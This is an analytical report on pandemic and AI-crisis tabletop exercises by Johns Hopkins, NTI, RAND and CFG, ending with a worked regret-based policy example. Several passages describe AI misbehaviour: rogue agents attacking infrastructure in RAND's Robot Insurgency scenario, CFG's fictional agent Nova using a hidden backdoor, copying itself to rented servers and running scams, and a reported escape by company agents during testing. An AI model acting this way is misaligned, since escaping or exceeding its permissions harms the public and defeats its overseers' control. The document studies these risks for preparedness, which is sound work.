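On 18 October 2019 the centre held Event 201 at a New York hotel, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The name refers to the roughly 200 epidemics the world already had to manage each year. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* page, 15 people played for three and a half hours in front of nearly 130 guests, and anyone could watch online.

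Clade X had dealt with one government, but Event 201 was mainly about business. The players included executives from Lufthansa, Marriott, UPS and Johnson & Johnson. Other players included Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and a senior official from its American counterpart.

A new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs and then to people in Brazil. It spreads slowly at first, then rapidly through the crowded poor districts of South American megacities, and air travellers carry it abroad. Cases double every week in the early months. Some countries control it for a while, but it keeps returning until no country can. After 18 months, 65 million people have died.

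News broadcasts and staff briefings led the players through four discussions. They had to consider who should get scarce medical supplies, whether to keep planes and goods moving, which parts of the economy to rescue, and how to deal with false information. The three hosts then issued seven recommendations:

1. Governments and companies should agree in advance how to use corporate transport, communications and distribution networks.
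2. They should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, so that poorer countries get a share.
3. Countries should keep travel and trade going.
4. Governments should pay for the capacity to develop and make vaccines, drugs and tests quickly.
5. Business leaders should press for more spending on preparedness.
6. International lenders should make more emergency money available, on flexible terms.
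7. Governments and media companies should prepare to counter false information.

Eric Toner, who led the exercise, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* that the centre's exercises were "primarily educational tools". They do not test whether a particular organisation's procedures work. The Oxford authors had proposed exercises to test international plans, but expected the main benefit to be greater awareness of how well prepared the world was.

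### Event 201 and Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of an unexplained outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, ten weeks after the exercise.

| | Event 201 | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | New coronavirus on pig farms in Brazil | New coronavirus, first detected in China; its origin remains disputed |
| Spread | Travellers and people with mild symptoms | The same, and people with no symptoms |
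| Control | Some countries succeed at first, then all fail | A few countries, such as New Zealand, held out until most people were vaccinated |
| Share of cases that were fatal | 7% | About 2% of confirmed cases by November 2021 |
| Deaths | 65 million in 18 months | More than 5 million recorded in nearly two years |
| Vaccine | None possible in the first year | First approvals within a year |
| Borders | Fear may lead to unjustified closures | Most countries restricted travel |
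| Scarce supplies | Countries may refuse to share | Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine |
| False information | A major problem | A major problem |
| Schools and stay-at-home orders | No session | Closures and lockdowns in much of the world |

The 7 per cent comes from a fact sheet by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019). The 2 per cent for Covid-19 follows from the totals in a later exercise report, and would be lower if it included unconfirmed infections. Many deaths also went unrecorded, but estimates that try to include them are still far below 65 million.

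The organisers expected no vaccine for a year, but this pessimism did less damage than it might have. They still recommended spending on faster development, and most people who received a Covid-19 vaccine did have to wait until the second year of the pandemic.

Their view of restrictions was a more serious weakness. The recommendations list the closure of shops and other customer-facing businesses among the harmful effects of fear and uncertainty in past outbreaks. A few months later, governments were ordering such closures to slow the virus, and had to decide when to start, whom to exempt and when to stop. Event 201 gave its players little practice in these decisions. The discussion concentrated on keeping business going, which isn't surprising given that an airline, a hotel chain and a delivery company took part.

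Hardly any of the advice could have taken effect in time. One of its footnotes dates from 5 December 2019, so the hosts were still working on the text less than four weeks before the WHO heard about Wuhan. Some of what they asked for already existed in a limited form:

- The WHO had contracts for a "virtual stockpile" of vaccine, but only for influenza.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, was already paying for research on coronavirus vaccines. Its chair, Jane Halton, played in Event 201.
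- The World Bank had created an emergency fund for pandemics in 2016, which the Oxford authors thought too small. It paid out about $196 million for Covid-19, beginning in the spring of 2020.

During the pandemic, governments spent heavily on vaccines, in line with the fourth recommendation, and many restricted travel, contrary to the third. The emergency itself is enough to explain both. Nobody seems to have shown that the New York exercise changed any player's decisions in 2020.

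### The claim that the organisers planned the pandemic

Within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan, people were asking whether Event 201 had predicted the outbreak, and some claimed that the organisers, or Bill Gates, had planned it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security responded in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), published on 24 January, when confirmed deaths still numbered in the dozens. The centre said that it had modelled a fictional pandemic and had explicitly stated that this was not a prediction. It added that the figures it used for the fictional virus did not resemble those of the real one, and that it was not now predicting 65 million deaths.

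The organisers based their fictional virus largely on SARS, a coronavirus that had spread internationally in 2003, and experts had worried about coronaviruses ever since. That explains the choice without a conspiracy. The exercise also got the country of origin, the severity and the vaccine wrong, and the organisers broadcast it live, both of which would be odd if it had been a plan for the pandemic.

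The organisers did make one general forecast, which was correct. They wrote that experts thought it was only a matter of time before an epidemic became a global pandemic. But forecasting that a pandemic will happen eventually is very different from knowing which virus will cause it and when.

Sympathetic readers could make a milder version of the same mistake. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* presented the 65 million deaths as "an estimate from a panel" of experts, though it described the number as probably far too high. The centre now opens its pages on these exercises with a notice that the scenario and its model inputs were fictional.

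Another exercise coincided with a real outbreak in 2022. In 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had held an exercise about a fictional monkeypox attack in May 2022. Real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries that month, and NTI noted on its website that social media posts were linking the two. The fictional virus killed 270 million people, while the real outbreak killed a few hundred at most in its first year. Occasional matches like this are unsurprising, because organisers tend to set their stories in the near future and use diseases that experts already worry about.

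### The Munich exercises

NTI's exercises come closest to the Oxford recommendation, because they bring together international players and simulate deliberate or engineered outbreaks. NTI has held them with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The first, on the eve of the 2019 conference, dealt with the response to a deliberate release, according to NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders*.

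The second exercise took place in February 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020) lists 14 players, including Haines, CEPI's chief executive Richard Hatchett and the African Union's commissioner for peace and security. Three of the 14 were leaders of NTI itself.

In the scenario, an engineered influenza virus spreads from Aplea, an invented middle-income country. Suspicion falls on a state laboratory, which Aplea says is doing defensive work. Former laboratory workers then reveal that it is a weapons facility and that the virus escaped by accident. More than 50 million people die. The players had to work out how to get investigators into a country that didn't want them, and how to collect evidence without delaying the medical response. They found that no international body had clear authority to investigate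 an outbreak that might be natural, accidental or deliberate.

NTI afterwards recommended a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a team from several countries that would investigate such cases. It also called for more openness about biological research and for a new international body to reduce the risks from biotechnology. The players did not write or endorse these recommendations.

For the third exercise, in March 2021, 19 people met online. Gao returned, and the head of the WHO's emergencies programme and the director of Africa's disease control agency also took part. Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac (2021), in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*, describe how the players learned the story in stages:

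1. Brinia, an invented country, reports 1,421 cases of an unusual strain of monkeypox during a national holiday. Nobody has issued an international warning, and the players discuss what should prompt one.
2. Seven months later the disease has reached 83 countries. Dranma acted early and has few deaths, while Cardus kept its economy open and has many. The players discuss when governments should act.
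3. Intelligence shows that terrorists made the virus with help from staff at a poorly supervised laboratory. The players discuss how to oversee research.
4. With the death toll at about 270 million, they discuss how poorer countries could pay for preparation.

The players wanted governments to settle on "triggers", conditions that would start a response before anyone could be certain it was necessary. They agreed less about supplies. Some preferred stockpiles, and others wanted governments to pay factories to keep production lines ready.

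Yassif and colleagues write that both the scenario and Covid-19 demonstrate the benefits of acting early. The scenario can't demonstrate this, because its writers decided that Dranma would do well and Cardus badly. The argument for triggers has to be based on what happened to real countries.

NTI made five recommendations this time. It repeated its calls for the Joint Assessment Mechanism and the biotechnology body, and added calls for national triggers, a fund of at least $10 billion a year, and a United Nations panel on medical supplies. It also wanted the WHO to replace its single emergency declaration with graded alerts.

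The fourth exercise was held online in 2022, and the fifth, in February 2025, turned to AI. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) report in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that 14 players in the fifth exercise responded to an engineered virus that kills 60 million people. The culprits are extremists who used AI tools for biological design while posing as a start-up company. In the last stage, the players became an international commission of inquiry and judged ways to prevent another such attack, considering whether each measure would work, whether it was feasible and how much it would hold back science. RAND has also run exercises on the misuse of AI to design pathogens, called Viral Uplift.

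The players liked managed access best, and none favoured waiting to see what happened. Under managed access, anyone may use low-risk tools after simple registration, but users of the most powerful tools must prove who they are and why they need them. The players also liked making research grants conditional on biosecurity. They were less sure about building automatic checks into the tools, and one said that current checks "aren't very good".

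NTI then recommended research into safeguards, national institutes for AI safety and security, a global platform for sharing good practice, and greater use of AI against pandemics. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes before the exercise, so in recommending national institutes NTI was partly asking other countries to do the same.

The players thought the developers of biological AI tools should lead in setting standards, and several cited the DNA synthesis industry as a model. Two of the 14 players worked for Twist Bioscience, a leading DNA synthesis company. They knew the subject well but also had an interest in how others saw their industry. None of the 14 represented a leading developer of AI models.

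The Contested Logistics Wargame II, held in Washington on 14 and 15 May 2026, brought health experts into military planning. It tested how American forces would keep themselves supplied in a conflict with a major power. The Pandora Report (2026) calls it one of the first exercises to plan deliberately for defence logistics and health security together. The Oxford authors had wanted the defence and health communities to cooperate, but across borders and against a shared threat.

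### From a proposal to a body that screens DNA orders

The biotechnology body that NTI recommended in 2020 and 2021 now exists. It focuses on companies that make DNA to order for laboratories. These companies can screen each order and customer so that nobody can buy the material for a dangerous pathogen. Participants in the 2021 exercise said that about 80 per cent of the companies belonged to a consortium that screens voluntarily. Screening costs money, so companies that don't screen have a price advantage.

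The dates show where the idea came from:

- **June 2018:** NTI, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum hold a closed meeting on the risks of biotechnology.
- **October 2018:** Boyle and Morhard (2018), in *Universal Platform to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*, propose a shared system for screening orders.
- **February 2019:** NTI holds its first exercise in Munich.
- **January 2020:** NTI and the World Economic Forum call for a common screening mechanism and describe a possible new international body.
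- **February 2020:** The second exercise takes place, and NTI recommends the body afterwards.
- **March 2021:** The third exercise takes place. NTI recommends the body again and lists DNA screening among its tasks.
- **February 2024:** NTI launches the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Munich, as NTI (2024) announced.

The screening proposal is therefore older than any of the Munich exercises, and NTI had publicly described the new body a month before the first exercise that recommended it. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* page traces the project to the programme that grew out of the 2018 meeting and does not credit the exercises.

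The exercises may still have helped NTI win support. In 2020 several private-sector players were surprised to learn how little international oversight of DNA synthesis there was. In 2021 several players argued for a new body, though at least one preferred to strengthen existing ones. NTI could learn from these discussions which objections to expect, and the conference gave it a prominent place to launch IBBIS. But no donor or government appears to have said that an exercise persuaded it, and NTI would probably have created IBBIS anyway.

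As with the AI workshops of 2017 to 2019, the same few people were involved in several of these projects, so agreement between an exercise and a policy paper is only weak evidence for their conclusions. Ryan Morhard, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, led Event 201 for the World Economic Forum and advised on the 2021 scenario. Piers Millett, who runs IBBIS, had commented on the Oxford report.

IBBIS offers companies a common screening tool, which should make checks cheaper for those that don't yet do them. But it cannot force companies to use the tool, and those that would rather not screen will continue not to unless a government requires it or customers insist on it.

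Other recommendations have had partial success. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, but it receives far less than $10 billion a year. In 2024 countries agreed to add a "pandemic emergency" to the WHO's existing emergency declaration, giving the WHO two levels of alarm. Official reviews of Covid-19 also recommended more money and better warnings during this period, so NTI's exercises were at most one influence among many.

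The link is slightly closer in research funding. After both the 2020 and 2021 exercises, NTI urged funders to consider biosecurity before awarding grants. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) announced a joint commitment to do so, with NTI, CEPI and two other funders as founding signatories. Hatchett played in the 2020 exercise while running CEPI and may have taken the idea from it, but NTI's 2018 proposals had already covered funding.

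Several players and organisers later had the authority to act on what they had rehearsed. Haines became the US director of national intelligence in 2021. Beth Cameron, who had led NTI's biological programme, returned to the White House that year to run the restored directorate for global health security. Both had held senior security posts before any of these exercises, which is largely why organisers wanted people like them to take part.

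## RAND's exercises on the day after an AI crisis

In RAND's exercises on advanced AI, as in the pandemic exercises, experienced people respond to a story the organisers wrote beforehand. But each session takes only two hours, so RAND can repeat a scenario with several groups and compare their advice. Its reports on the series share the title *Infinite Potential*, the name of the platform RAND uses to run the sessions.

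### Why plan for the day after

RAND launched its work on AGI in December 2023 to study how the American government should respond if AGI emerges, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the exercises in *Infinite Potential*. They think the effects of AGI are so large, and their details so uncertain, that the government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. It is more likely to make policy crisis by crisis, as incidents force it to decide. Officials can still prepare by working out what they would need to know, what tools they would want, and which plans they should have ready.

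*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) supports this with three cases from American foreign policy. George W. Bush planned to reduce the country's commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to withdraw from the Middle East when revolutions in the Arab world kept him involved. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia, which then invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but had mostly not planned for what they might cause.

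The three cases all concern war and diplomacy. Governments also sometimes make AI policy without a catastrophe to prompt it, as when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. A plan can still be worth making if a crisis is reasonably likely and officials would otherwise have to improvise. The danger is that officials come to see the crisis as the natural time to act and do less to prevent it.

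### Two hours and two turns

The "The Day After" method is older than the current interest in AGI. RAND researchers used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons before applying it to information warfare in 1995, according to *Strategic Information Warfare*. They ran the 1995 exercise six times in five months, revising it as they went. Its scenario was a future conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia.

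A session on AGI usually goes like this:

1. Ten to 16 people meet without having to prepare. In many sessions they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.
2. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff have drafted, and agree on advice for the president.
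3. In the second turn, they learn what has happened since, which is usually bad news. They advise the president again and reconsider what they said the first time.
4. In some sessions, they also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or softened its effects.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and sort their findings under three headings. Issues are the judgements the advice depended on, such as who was behind an attack. Capabilities are things the government would want to be able to do, such as trace the attack. Playbooks are prepared response plans, such as one for contacting other governments and agreeing on a joint response.

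The second turn follows the script regardless of what the players advised in the first, which makes runs easier to compare. But a session can therefore show only what people would recommend, not whether it would work.

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. At two hours a session, that averages about 13 players.

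### Robot Insurgency

Four groups played the Robot Insurgency scenario over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

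All four groups discussed who was most likely to have done it, because their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | What participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly, in many countries at once | Partner whose help is needed at once |

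Participants thought these responses were incompatible, so a wrong guess could do more harm than a delay. If the committee blamed China when an uncontrolled AI was responsible, American ships could head for the Taiwan Strait and China could put its forces on alert. Meanwhile, the AI would keep spreading through both countries' networks, and neither government would share what it knew. If the committee made the opposite mistake, American officials might reveal their most vulnerable networks to China while China was attacking them.

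This led participants to look for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. They named stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These come close to being robust options. But carrying some of them out would do harm, as hospitals and banks may depend on a data centre that the government cuts off. The "no-regret" label may therefore fit preparing to isolate data centres better than isolating them. Participants wanted better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

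A week later in the scenario, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups now wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The groups also wanted to better understand what might motivate such an agent, and to have a channel to China for discussing rogue AI in place before any crisis.

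Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought that ordinary people might have to destroy machines that posed a threat. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message.

Smith and colleagues report three main priorities from the four runs:

1. **Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks.** The government would need to study an unfamiliar AI model quickly, work out where it came from and develop countermeasures. Much of the necessary talent works at private AI companies, and the owners of the affected networks hold much of the information.
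2. **Stronger critical infrastructure.** Participants wanted secure communications, and backup systems in case the main ones were beyond repair.
3. **A detailed response plan.** Officials should be able to find compromised machines, track them and shut them down. Participants doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. Some thought that the off switches would have to be physical, and many of the machines might be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too.

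The scenario almost guarantees the first priority, because people who spend an hour on a mysterious attack will want a better way to identify attackers. The incompatible responses are more informative, because they show why early certainty would matter so much and what officials might do without it.

All four groups recommended measures that required coordination with companies and foreign governments, but participants in only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network they needed for this. A government could fix that weakness before a crisis by giving the relevant officials a separate communications system and making them practise with it.

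Some participants in every run also wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against it. Continuing development could conflict with isolating data centres and could mean building powerful systems in a hurry just after losing control of others. A playbook would have to specify who could authorise this work and what checks would still apply.

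### Viral Uplift

RAND has run Viral Uplift more often. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. The scenario begins with the accidental release of a virus made with the help of AI. The virus causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

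Participants disagreed about how much AI changes the threat. If it mainly helps people who could already make biological weapons, governments can concentrate on finding those people. If it lets many others make them, there may be too many people to watch, and restricting the AI models becomes more attractive. Participants debated both approaches and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They also had to consider when another country's weapons programme would justify a threat or an attack.

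Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Early detection helps no matter how an outbreak begins, so a government can justify paying for it without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

RAND's players put more weight on detection than NTI's players did in 2025, probably because RAND's players had to deal with a pandemic already under way. The top choice among NTI's players was managed access to biological design tools.

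### China, the economy and actors outside government

The Two Moonshots exercise is about a race rather than an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

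Participants wanted to know whether either claim was true. A company that asks for public help has a reason to exaggerate, and the government would need its own experts to check. Participants also disagreed about how large an advantage the first country to reach AGI would gain, and how long it would last.

Participants' advice depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. People who expected whoever came first to gain a decisive advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. More information about China's programme would not settle this disagreement by itself, because people also disagree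 partly about which catastrophe to guard against.

In October 2025, Girven said forthcoming reports would cover Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series. RAND has since examined economic disruption further. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), published on 16 November, brings together 26 games based on two scenarios. Participants considered what a country would need if public trust in its institutions, its economy and its technical control of AI were all at risk of collapse.

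RAND has also looked beyond governments. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, combine observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the work on advanced AI. Their suggestions have clearer owners than many of those from the security exercises:

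- AI developers and cloud companies could have staff dedicated to AI risk and a formal route for raising concerns with senior management.
- Smaller firms could put a named executive in charge, keep a list of their AI uses and make sure that people can override the important ones.
- Investors, insurers and large customers could require evidence of safety before they do business with a developer.
- Employers and unions could plan retraining for workers who may lose their jobs.

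An insurer can act on such advice without a new law if it sees a business reason to. It is hard to tell how much the games contributed, though, because the findings also draw on the interviews and the literature.

### What participants hoped to prevent and what they expected to endure

Participants in the crisis scenarios doubted they could stop the underlying threat once it had spread. In Robot Insurgency, many thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible. In Viral Uplift, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), containing the AI capability looked unlikely to be feasible, and participants consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, better detection and partnerships with companies.

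In RAND's European exercises, the threat becomes harder to control between turns. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials can pressure the developer, but they would have to admit that they had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safety constraints becomes available for anyone to download, and officials lose the leverage they had over the first developer.

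Participants mostly hoped to prevent further damage. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted to stop follow-up attacks, keep vital services running and deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis. Two Moonshots left more room for prevention because nothing had gone wrong yet, but participants disagreed about what to prevent.

Some of this pessimism comes from the format. Players who start after a virus has been released can't prevent its release. The scenario would presumably produce more ideas for prevention if it began six months earlier, with a company deciding whether to publish its model. Working backwards at the end of a session helps, but RAND does this only in some runs. Its findings are therefore most useful for the response and resilience layers of defence, and a government shouldn't conclude from them that prevention is hopeless.

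Endurance is also harder when the threat can plan. An AI agent that controls factories and reads messages might look for backup systems, so participants who wanted to use those systems to restart critical infrastructure would first have to keep them out of its reach.

### Objections and RAND's replies

Most people in the Robot Insurgency runs were not current or former officials. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places across the four groups. One group of 12 had nine junior analysts and only one current or former official. The other groups included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from several departments, and in two of those groups some people played roles they knew from experience. But even the former deputy secretaries played without staff, rival departments or real voters.

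Smith and colleagues wanted participants with a wide range of experience because nobody knows what form an AI crisis will take, and they kept the sessions short so that more people could take part. This reasoning is good for an exercise meant to collect ideas, but weaker for one meant to show what a real committee would advise, because analysts may repeat the proposals they make at work.

The European sessions partly answer the objection. Each had 15 to 20 senior officials, though they played cabinet ministers rather than themselves. They spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. NTI's players had asked for similar triggers in 2021. The European officials also wanted independent experts to evaluate AI models, as participants in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency had. The agreement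 is encouraging, but RAND used much the same questions and format each time. Giving the notes to outside analysts who didn't know RAND's conclusions would be a stronger test.

Elected politicians have also taken part in this kind of exercise. *Red Kraken* describes one that the think tank CSIS ran in July 2026 with members of two committees of the House of Representatives. The members played the American side in a crisis set in 2027, against an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Unlike most of RAND's analysts, they can write laws and approve budgets afterwards.

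Another problem is that RAND chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI in Robot Insurgency, so the script was always going to make the agents responsible. The fact that four groups accepted this in the second turn isn't evidence of how likely such a loss of control is. Girven replies that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". That is fair, but preparation costs money, and the exercises don't help a government with a limited budget decide how much to spend on preparing for a robot insurgency rather than a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack.

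The exercises also provide little evidence about value for money. Participants could ask for secure communications, backups for food and finance, and an office to analyse AI, without having to choose between all of these. The analysts also recorded capabilities that participants only implied would be useful, so the results partly reflect the analysts' own judgement. One improvement would be to start each session by giving players a fixed budget to spend before they learn what the crisis is.

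Smith and colleagues proposed something similar in October 2025. In future runs, players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or start with better-protected infrastructure, so that researchers could see how much each investment helped. This would turn the exercise into an alternative conditions game. If groups that could identify the attacker still gave contradictory advice, for example, the government might do better to spend money on backups than on tracing attacks. RAND might also give participants a finished playbook and ask them to find its faults.

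Some of RAND's donors have also funded the risk centres. They include Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI, and Open Philanthropy, which was a major funder of FHI in Oxford. RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and it publishes their names so that readers can judge for themselves. There is no sign that Tallinn or anyone else changed a conclusion. But donors can still affect which questions researchers have time to study, and shared funding makes agreement between RAND and CSER less independent, as it does for CSER and FLI.

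It is less clear who will carry out the plans. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it arrives. But Smith and colleagues list areas for investment by the American government "or other actors", and participants weren't sure whether a government unit or a partnership with companies should analyze rogue AI. Until someone assigns and funds that work, the next committee will have the same gaps.

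### AI companies rehearse the aftermath

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article published on 9 October 2026, reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were also privately rehearsing what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from their money, the internet, or even power and water.

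This is close to the opening of Robot Insurgency, but the executives focused on the public and political revolt that might come next. The planners expected Democrats to gain power in the November elections and to move quickly to shut down AI after a disaster. They also expected obstacles, including a Congress that understood the technology poorly and an economy that depended heavily on AI investment. They prepared mainly by racing to educate members of Congress. The executives knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

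OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

The companies seem to share RAND's premise that a crisis will lead to policy, and have concluded that it helps to have proposals ready. But their proposals will tend to protect their business, unlike a government's playbook, which ought to protect the public.

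Preparing for a backlash can still do some good. Members of Congress who understand AI are less likely to pass a useless law in a panic, and a well-designed law could prevent a second disaster. Fear of public anger also gives companies a reason to be careful. But briefing a senator would not stop an agent from escaping during an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or restore a city's water supply.

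One way to separate the two kinds of preparation is to ask whether a measure would still help if no voter or politician heard of it. A plan to defend the chief executive's reputation would not help, but better containment of agents during testing would, as would a tested procedure for cutting off a model that criminals were using or an agreement to send the government technical details of an attack within an hour.

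Proposed laws need similar scrutiny. A bill to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI has support from both parties and some in the industry, according to Curi, but experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Participants in Robot Insurgency also questioned whether machines could be shut down across the country. If companies back a switch that doesn't work, they may calm the public without making anyone safer. They could test the switch by rehearsing a shutdown with cloud providers and officials, then publish how long it took and which systems stayed on.

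## Testing policies against several AI futures

RAND's players dealt with one crisis at a time, but a plan for a robot attack may be of little use if AI progress stalls or a few companies come to control the technology. Scenario planning, which Shell made famous, lets a government look for options that are robust across several AI futures. Experts disagree widely about how likely each future is, so officials need a way to choose policies that doesn't depend on agreed probabilities.

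The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, described five AI futures in 2025 and then proposed twenty policies for Europe that are meant to work in all of them.

### Five futures from nine yes-or-no questions

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, set out the five futures:

- **Plateau:** AI runs short of good training data and progress slows. Cheap models spread widely and Europe catches up.
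- **Big AI:** AI agents take over much office work, and a handful of American companies control them.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China put state money into secret AI projects, each hoping for a military advantage.
- **Diplomacy:** A frightening accident pushes governments to cooperate on safety.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems take over the research that improves them, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow.

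CFG's *The future of AI* tells its scenarios as year-by-year stories, each with two endings. In the Diplomacy scenario, the accident involves Nova, a fictional company's AI agent. A user tells Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor that it had hidden in the company's systems months earlier, copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the company and the American military shut it down. Nobody dies, but within months governments are pooling money for safety research.

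CFG built the futures from nine factors, chosen from 25 that could shape AI to be as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, can AI make AI research at least three times faster? Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival? Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models?

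Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers threw out sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these after feedback from a panel of 20 experts. For example, the first draft of Arms Race ended in open conflict. Reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the researchers added it as a second ending.

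Some of the cuts were debatable. CFG ruled out an arms race in which AI has not yet sped up AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority until it had. But governments could also race because they expect that speedup. CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. Leaving them out makes policies against misuse look more necessary than they would in a fuller set of futures.

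CFG considered giving each future a probability but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through every one. Parts of the scenarios are already out of date. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, which has not happened. A later slowdown would still raise many of the same questions.

### Choosing without probabilities: a worked example

Suppose a government has three plans. Plan A helps businesses adopt AI quickly, plan C prepares to shut down dangerous AI projects, and plan B does some of both. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good).

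| Plan | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7.4 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.6 | 8 |

If every future gets the same weight, A has the best average. But A fails completely in Takeoff, and a government that had chosen it would then wish it had chosen C. Regret measures how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same future:

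regret = best score in that future − the option's own score

In Takeoff the best score is C's 9, so A's regret is 9 and B's is 3. In Plateau the best score is A's 10, so B's regret is 4 and C's is 8. Across all five futures, the largest regret is 9 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret therefore chooses B, although B is not the best plan in any future. B is also robust if a score of 6 is acceptable.

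The average looks neutral, but equal weights amount to a forecast that each future has a 20 per cent chance. Suppose instead that Takeoff has probability t and the other four futures share the rest equally. The averages are then:

- A: 9.25 × (1 − t)
- B: 6
- C: 3.5 + 5.5t

A is best until t reaches about 35 per cent, B from there to about 45 per cent, and C above that. So people don't always need to agree on the probability of Takeoff to choose the same policy. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent would both choose A if they went by the average.

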